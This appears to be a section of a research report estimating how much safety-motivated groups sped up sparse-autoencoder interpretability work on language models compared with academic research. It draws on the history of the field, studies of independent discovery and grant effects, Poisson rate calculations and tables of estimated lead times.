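By the end of 2021, training an SAE on a language model required no new mathematics. Machine-learning researchers had published one-pass encoders, L1 penalties and top-k rules by 2014, and Yun, Chen, Olshausen and LeCun had learned a dictionary for BERT in two days on a gaming graphics card.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, describes SAEs in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) as an existing method from signal processing, and traces the idea of superposition to compressed sensing and to Arora's 2016 work on word senses. He says Anthropic found the new use for SAEs "in parallel with others", presumably meaning the groups around Sharkey and Cunningham. Those groups were also safety-motivated, so the remark doesn't show that academics were close behind.

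Saphra and Wiegreffe describe two communities that studied language models side by side. When Olah named mechanistic interpretability in 2020, it was new within computer vision, but language researchers were already studying the internals of their models. The Circuits researchers moved on to language models in 2021 and did not engage with this existing field, although their work continued its goals and methods. Popular introductions to mechanistic interpretability often begin their account of language models in 2021 or 2022.

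One example is activation patching, in which researchers copy an activation from one run of a model into another and observe how the output changes. Two groups applied it to neural networks in 2020, though a popular 2022 guide by Neel Nanda credited it to a 2022 paper. Anyone who learned a dictionary for a language model in 2021 could have tested its features in much the same way.

By 2023, language researchers were complaining publicly that earlier work was being reinvented or ignored. Jacob Andreas joked on social media that it was the time of year to "reinvent probing again". Yonatan Belinkov wrote that a paper on controlling language models through their internal representations had ignored about five years of earlier work.

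Stephen Casper made a similar charge from within AI safety. In February 2023, seven months before the first full papers on SAEs for language models, he published *EIS V Blind Spots in AI Safety Interpretability Research*. He argued that polysemanticity and superposition, as safety researchers called them, were closely related to what academics studied as entanglement. He thought academic research on disentanglement, which trains networks so that each unit stands for one factor, had produced several useful methods for making networks interpretable by design, while safety researchers had produced none. He also pointed to academic work on translating networks into programs or decision trees, and thought some of it was ahead of the safety community's work on that community's own goals. One reader added that causal scrubbing, a technique safety researchers had developed for testing explanations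 of a network, seemed closely related to research by Geiger, Icard and Potts.

These complaints show that the safety groups often overlooked earlier work, but few are about dictionary learning. The social media posts are mostly about probes, the geometry of word meaning and controlling models through their representations. Disentanglement changes how a network is trained, whereas an SAE is applied to a network that has already been trained. Another reader of Casper's post objected that people publish on the same general idea all the time but rarely do exactly the same technical work.

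Saphra and Wiegreffe call sparse encoding a longstanding interest of language researchers and cite seven papers from 2018 to 2023. Four of these date from 2021 or later, when academics could have followed up the BERT dictionary. Two of the four are about word vectors, one is about sparse attention, and one looks for small sets of existing neurons responsible for a behaviour. None of the four learned a dictionary for the activations of a transformer.

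Anthropic and Conjecture both cited Olshausen and Field, so the safety groups also did not reinvent the core method. In 2022 they seem to have missed its closest applications and some lessons language researchers had learned from probing. By 2019, for instance, critics had found that many probing methods seemed to extract more information from random embeddings than from trained ones. Thomas Heap and colleagues published a systematic version of this comparison for SAEs only in January 2025.

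### What academics left undone

The main evidence that academics would not have got there as soon is that they had the BERT dictionary and did little with it. In more than two years, only Gábor Berend is known to have published further academic work that used dictionary learning on a transformer, and he did so to improve performance on language tasks.

This evidence is more useful because the two communities had little contact. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, most mechanistic interpretability research before mid-2023 appeared on blogs and forums, in chat groups or at invitation-only workshops. Some people in the safety community opposed publishing it at all, because they feared it would speed up dangerous AI capabilities. Many language researchers did not know the other community existed. Language researchers can therefore serve as a rough comparison group. They had language models, suitable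 tools and a popular workshop of their own, but they did not scale up dictionary learning.

The comparison is limited because it covers a short period, and language was still a minority interest in machine learning when that period began. At ICML 2020, a leading machine-learning conference, over three times as many papers referred to the main computer vision conference as to any of the conferences in computational linguistics. A larger field might have produced a follow-up sooner.

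Facebook, now Meta, employed LeCun and had large models and plenty of computing power, but its AI research was not mainly motivated by catastrophic risk. If expertise and money had been enough, it could have trained large dictionaries in 2021 or 2022, but it published no such work.

Academics also had less reason to care about polysemantic neurons. A linguist who wants to know whether BERT distinguishes singular from plural can train a probe without needing single neurons to be readable. Polysemanticity is a serious obstacle only for someone who wants a complete account of a network. Amodei says that researchers realised in the early 2020s that superposition would be a central problem for language models, much worse than in vision. They had to be attempting a complete account to notice this.

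Access to models and computing power mattered most at the largest scale. After the one-layer results of October 2023, a major concern was that the method might not be feasible for state-of-the-art models. Templeton and colleagues write that scaling sparse autoencoders then became a major priority for their team. They published results for Claude 3 Sonnet about eight months after the one-layer results. They kept the model proprietary for safety and competitive reasons, so outsiders could not have done the same experiment.

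Saphra and Wiegreffe document the older community's complaints at length, but they still credit the newer community with the field's "newfound popularity" and much of its recent growth. Their view is more convincing than a similar claim from a safety group would be.

Academics can reasonably dispute some of this. Interpretability was already growing in computational linguistics before the safety groups arrived, and popularity does not by itself show progress. Academics may also have had sound reasons to pass over dictionary learning. Most language researchers wanted to detect concepts chosen in advance, and when researchers compared the methods in 2025, linear probes usually did this at least as well as SAEs. If academics were right to pass it over, the safety groups had a real lead, but in a method that was less useful to academics than its later popularity suggests.

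Lack of computing power can't explain why academics didn't do the 2023 experiments first, which also weakens the argument about resources. Those experiments used small models, and Amodei encourages academics to join the field partly because many of its questions don't need huge computing power. The safety groups can answer that interest was the scarce resource, and that they supplied it. Amodei also complains of cultural resistance in academia and mentions reports that ICML had rejected a popular workshop on mechanistic interpretability for unconvincing reasons. If academics resisted the subject even after its successes, they might have been slower still without the safety groups. But academics may have objected to the community and its claims more than to the technique.

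### How common independent discovery is

Sociologists have long discussed the idea that discoveries are inevitable. In *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, Ogburn and Thomas (1922) listed 148 inventions that several people had made independently at about the same time. Kelly (2010) reports that they searched biographies, letters and notebooks for cases between 1420 and 1901. At least six men claimed to have independently applied electricity to the railway, and Ogburn and Thomas asked whether the electric railway was inevitable once railways and electric motors existed. One could also ask whether SAEs for language models were inevitable once sparse coding and transformers existed.

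Robert Merton went further in 1961, proposing that all discoveries are in principle multiples (discoveries made independently by more than one person) and that those made only once are the ones that need a special explanation. *Classics in Historiography of Science*, a university blog post, quotes the passage.

A list of multiples shows that independent discovery happens but not how often, because it leaves out all the discoveries that only one person made. Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, reviews studies that try to count both. In one of them, Warren Hagstrom asked 1,947 academics in 1966 whether someone had already beaten them to the result of their current project, and 1.2 per cent said yes. If they were on average halfway through, the chance of being beaten on a whole project was about 2.5 per cent. Other studies used different definitions:

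| Field and period | What counted as independent discovery | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Four sciences, 1966 | Someone else published the result first | About 2.5% of projects |
| Structural biology, 1999–2017 | Two teams worked on the same or a closely related protein | 2.9% of proteins |
| Evolutionary medicine, 2007–2011 | Several papers introduced the same lasting new term in one year | 5.6% of terms, probably an overestimate |
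| US patents, 1998–2014 | The patent office had to decide between rival claims | At most 0.02% of patents |

Clancy uses these figures to estimate how long the world would wait if a researcher dropped an idea. If the chance that someone else publishes it is p per year, the chance that nobody does so in 20 years is

(1 − p)²⁰

If a typical idea has a 2 to 3 per cent chance of being rediscovered each year, the chance that nobody rediscovers it within two decades is between 54 and 67 per cent.

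We can't apply this directly to SAEs. The structural biologists had to choose the same protein or a close relative, whereas interpretability researchers could have used any of several sparse methods on any of dozens of open models. Independent discovery is more likely when so many variants would have served the purpose.

Clancy also concludes that independent discovery is relatively common for ideas that people know will be important. Anthropic's researchers saw superposition as the main obstacle to explaining language models, so a remedy for it was obviously important to them, while most language researchers saw that remedy as one possible method among many. The idea could therefore have been nearly inevitable among people with the safety groups' goals and easy for everyone else to miss.

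Research communities can diverge when they are isolated from each other. During the First World War, the share of scientists' citations that went to work from the enemy side fell by 85 per cent, and Clancy reports that the titles of papers from the two sides became less alike each year. During the Cold War, Soviet and American mathematicians developed different specialities. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on a problem for 20 years when he asked a Soviet colleague for help and learned that Soviet scientists had done a lot of work on such problems. The interpretability communities were much less separated, because anyone could read Anthropic's website, but even this mild separation makes it less surprising that two groups working on similar models chose different problems.

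### Failed attempts, unnoticed results and lost races

In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, Merton (1963) limited his own earlier argument in two ways. He noted that historians know who made a discovery but usually don't know how many others worked on the same problem and failed. Nobody can say how many people have to work on a problem before a solution becomes likely. If funders support only one or two groups, a discovery that looked inevitable may not happen in that period.

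Suppose each group that works on a problem has a 10 per cent chance of solving it within a few years. The chance that at least one of n groups succeeds is

1 − 0.9ⁿ

which is 88 per cent for 20 groups but only 27 per cent for three. The safety groups increased n. They attracted people to polysemanticity who would not otherwise have worked on it, and this made success more likely whoever happened to publish first.

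The other limitation is that a published result is sometimes overlooked until someone finds it again. Merton therefore distinguished between redundant discoveries and superfluous ones, because a second discovery may add nothing new and still be the one that changes the field. The BERT dictionary of 2021 was largely overlooked. The 2023 papers repeated its central idea with an encoder that needed less computation, better tests and a theory that explained why the results mattered, and they started a research programme.

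This also weakens a common argument for low additionality. If academics could overlook a paper co-written by LeCun and Olshausen, they could also have overlooked a later one. An independent academic paper on SAEs in 2024 or 2025 would not necessarily have had the same effect as the 2023 papers.

Research on scientists whose rivals published first offers another test. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, studied races to determine the structure of proteins. Structural biologists deposit their models in a shared database, usually before publication, so the database shows which teams had already done the work when a rival published first. The losing teams received 21 per cent fewer citations, but according to Hill and Stein's 2023 draft, they were only 2.6 per cent less likely to publish.

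If scientists who are beaten to a result nearly always publish anyway, academics who were close to the results of September and October 2023 should have published soon afterwards. The nearest candidates are *Codebook Features*, which came partly from Stanford, and the study of image classifiers by David Klindt and his co-authors. Both appeared in October 2023 and discussed superposition. No academic paper from the following months is known to describe a large dictionary for a language model that was begun without knowledge of the safety groups' work. This suggests that academics were not about to produce the same result.

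The inference is weaker for machine learning than for structural biology, where the teams Hill and Stein studied had finished most of their work when a rival published. A researcher who has only begun training SAEs can easily change the project and present it as an improvement on the published method. Such a paper would cite *Towards Monosemanticity* and look like a follow-up, even if its authors had the idea first.

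### What grants add

Economists have measured how much research funding adds to what would have happened without it, though not for interpretability. In *The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity* (2011), Brian Jacob and Lars Lefgren used the funding cut-off at the US National Institutes of Health to compare similar successful and unsuccessful applicants. A grant of about $1.7 million led to only one additional publication over the next five years, an increase of 7 per cent. They suggest that many unsuccessful applicants found money elsewhere.

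This would be a poor estimate for the grants that supported SAE research in 2023. The unsuccessful applicants in Jacob and Lefgren's study included many established scientists who had laboratories and other possible funders. Logan Riggs, Robert Huben and the MATS programme participants were mostly newcomers, and few other funders would have paid them to study superposition. Their grants probably made more difference per dollar. Jacob and Lefgren also counted publications, whereas the question for SAEs is mainly when the research would have happened and what topics it would have covered.

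In *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), Kyle Myers studied how biomedical scientists responded when the National Institutes of Health offered money for particular subjects. He found that it takes substantial funding to move a scientist even to a slightly different topic. If machine-learning academics were equally reluctant, they would have been slow to take up dictionary learning on their own. But they seem to change subjects more readily, since they need no new laboratory. Many switched to language models within a few years of GPT-3.

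The reviews of company subsidies mentioned in the first section apply even less here. They are about whether public money increases a company's research spending, and none of the SAE work at Anthropic or OpenAI depended on such a subsidy.

### A rate from one event

One can also try to estimate the rate of independent academic work from the record itself. Suppose such work appears at random at a constant average rate of r per year. The number of events in T years then follows a Poisson distribution:

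P(n events) = e^(−rT)·(rT)ⁿ/n!

Google released BERT in October 2018. In the five years from then to September 2023, there is one known case of academics learning a dictionary to explain a transformer, the study by Yun and colleagues, which gives a rate of 0.2 per year.

The uncertainty around this figure is enormous. The lower end of the 95 per cent range is the rate at which there would be only a 2.5 per cent chance of seeing any event in five years:

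1 − e^(−5r) = 0.025, which gives r ≈ 0.005

The upper end is the rate at which there would be only a 2.5 per cent chance of seeing at most one:

e^(−5r)·(1 + 5r) = 0.025, which gives r ≈ 1.1

The average wait for another such study is 1/r, which could be from 0.9 to 200 years. The chance of one appearing within two years is 1 − e^(−2r), which is between 1 and 89 per cent.

A different definition of an event changes the result considerably:

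| What counts as an event | Period | Events | Rate per year | Average wait in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study that learned a dictionary to explain a transformer | Oct 2018 – Sep 2023 | 1 | 0.005–1.1 | 0.9–200 |
| Further study of this kind after the BERT dictionary | Jun 2021 – Sep 2023 | 0 | 0–1.6 | 0.6 or more |
| Group that learned a dictionary for a transformer, for any purpose | Oct 2018 – Sep 2023 | 2 | 0.05–1.4 | 0.7–21 |
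| Study that decomposed a transformer's activations without labels, by any method | Jun 2021 – Sep 2023 | 4 | 0.5–4.6 | 0.2–2.1 |

The last row uses the follow-up studies found for the section on academic work before 2023. It gives the shortest waits, but only because it includes clustering and independent component analysis, which can't describe superposition. The formula requires independent events, but two of the row's four studies come from Berend, so they are not independent. Adding any study missing from the count would raise the rates.

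The table is mainly useful for checking confident claims. The claim that academics would certainly have done the work by 2024 requires a rate near the top of these ranges, and the claim that they would never have done it requires one near the bottom, but the record before September 2023 is compatible with both rates.

### What else changed after 2022

The Poisson calculation assumes a constant rate, which is wrong. Language models became the main focus of machine learning after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and they would have attracted many more academics to interpretability even if no safety group had worked on it.

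If the boom tripled the rate from 0.2 to 0.6 new studies per year, the average wait for one would fall from 5 years to 1.7, and the chance of at least one within two years would rise from 33 to 70 per cent. The factor of three is an assumption, but any large increase in the number of researchers would have this kind of effect.

The boom can't explain why the safety groups started. Anthropic published *Toy Models of Superposition* two months before ChatGPT appeared, and Conjecture's researchers had already done much of the work for their December 2022 report when ChatGPT came out. The boom does shorten the period for which the safety groups deserve credit, because academics would have had stronger reasons to study language models from 2023 onwards. But the boom isn't entirely independent of the safety motive, since concern about AI risk was one reason for founding OpenAI.

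The many academic papers on SAEs since 2023 are weak evidence that academics would have done the work anyway, because most of them explain, test or improve the method that the safety groups had already published. The communities have also partly merged, so academics who attend meetings with the safety groups are no longer a separate comparison group. Saphra and Wiegreffe describe how established language researchers adopted the term "mechanistic interpretability" because students and funders were interested in it. Potts (2025) mentions in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* that by August 2025, Anthropic and the interpretability company Goodfire were jointly inviting academic and industry researchers to a meeting about the next five years of the field.

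The same papers don't prove high additionality either. Some of the researchers who wrote them would have started studying language models during the boom and written about probes, attention or causal methods instead. A few might have come to dictionary learning for language models from computer vision, where Fel and others were already using it to extract concepts. This is the most plausible academic route to large dictionaries, because researchers there already had the mathematics and an interest in explaining networks. They would have needed only to scale up their dictionaries and apply them to a language model.

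Companies might also have paid for the work without any concern about catastrophic risk. Amodei writes that Anthropic will try to use interpretability to gain a commercial advantage, especially in industries where customers value explanations. He notes that the law requires explanations for some decisions, such as those on mortgages, which can rule out opaque models. He tells competitors to invest more in interpretability if they don't want Anthropic to have this advantage.

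But he wrote this in 2025, and by his own account Anthropic made interpretability central to its direction when it was founded in 2021, before it had a product to sell. A company with purely commercial aims would also have had little reason to choose SAEs. To detect a known problem or change a model's style, engineers can use probes, prompts or fine-tuning, which are cheaper and did better in most of the 2025 tests. Cataloguing millions of features makes more sense for someone who worries about dangers that nobody has thought to test for. A commercial team might also have kept its methods private. Companies would probably have funded some interpretability research, but less of it would have gone into large public dictionaries.

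### The research that SAEs displaced

A full account of what SAE research added has to subtract the research that people would have done instead. Suppose people spent 100 working years on SAEs, of which 40 came from people who would not otherwise have worked on interpretability and 60 from people who would have worked on it using other methods. If a year of SAE research is worth as much as a year of the alternative, interpretability gains 40 years' worth of research. If it is worth half as much, the 100 years of SAE research are worth 50 years of the alternative, and subtracting the 60 years forgone leaves a net loss of 10.

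These figures are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. They show that a group can enlarge a field and still leave it worse off if it attracts too many people to a weak method. In 2025, Google DeepMind's team speculated that the field had put too much effort into SAEs. Researchers could instead have worked on probes, causal methods or the disentanglement research that Casper thought safety researchers had neglected. Saphra and Wiegreffe also mention linguistics and automata theory, which the older community uses and which remain a small but growing niche in mechanistic interpretability.

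Newcomers, too, might otherwise have worked on other safety problems. If someone who joined MATS to reduce the risks from AI spent a year training SAEs rather than working on another safety problem, that year added to interpretability research but not to the total amount of safety research.

Without the safety groups, some of the displacement might still have happened, but later. If academics had discovered SAEs in 2025, they might have gone through the same cycle of enthusiasm and disappointment a few years later. In that case, the early start also meant that researchers learned sooner that SAEs seldom beat simple methods at detecting known concepts.

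### Estimates by component

The lead times in the table below are this report's own estimates. Each is how much later a result would probably have appeared than it did, without the safety motive and its funding. The delays overlap because later work depended on earlier work, so adding them up would overstate the total.

- **Theory.** Arora's word senses and compressed sensing supplied most of the ideas in *Toy Models of Superposition*. Few academics had a reason to combine them into an explanation of polysemantic neurons, so the range is wide.
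- **The 2023 demonstration.** The estimate starts from the average wait of 1.7 years under a tripled rate. The range on either side reflects judgement, since the counts alone would allow almost any figure.
- **Frontier scale.** Academics could not have trained SAEs on Claude or GPT-4 without the companies' help. They could have moved to large open models later, and a company might have done the work for commercial reasons without publishing it.
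- **Public tools.** Fudan University's Llama Scope appeared two months after Gemma Scope, which suggests that universities could build such collections once they had a reason to. Most of the delay would therefore come from the late demonstration.
- **Circuit tracing.** Academics had causal methods for neural networks by 2020. But tracing a model's computation through learned dictionaries in every layer took a large team and a lot of computing power, and even the later work with ordinary neurons borrowed much of its procedure from Anthropic.
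- **Evaluation.** Academics were quick to test SAEs and had older methods to draw on, so the safety groups had little lead in evaluation as such. The tests needed dictionaries to work on, and these would have come later.

| Component | Nearest academic precedent | Scarce input | Plausible lead time | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theory of superposition | Word senses, 2016; compressed sensing, 2006 | A reason to explain polysemantic neurons | 1 to 5 years | Low |
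| Demonstration on small language models | BERT dictionary, 2021 | People willing to pursue it | 1 to 3 years | Low to moderate |
| Frontier scale | None of comparable size | Private weights and computing power | 2 years or more, possibly never in public | Moderate |
| Public tools | Code and website for the BERT dictionary, 2021 | Engineering time and computing power | 1 to 3 years | Low to moderate |
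| Circuit tracing | Causal methods for neural networks, 2020 | A large team and dictionaries for every layer | 2 to 5 years | Low |
| Evaluation | Word intrusion tests, 2012; random baselines for probes, 2018 | Public dictionaries to test | 1 to 3 years, nearly all from the wait for dictionaries | Moderate |
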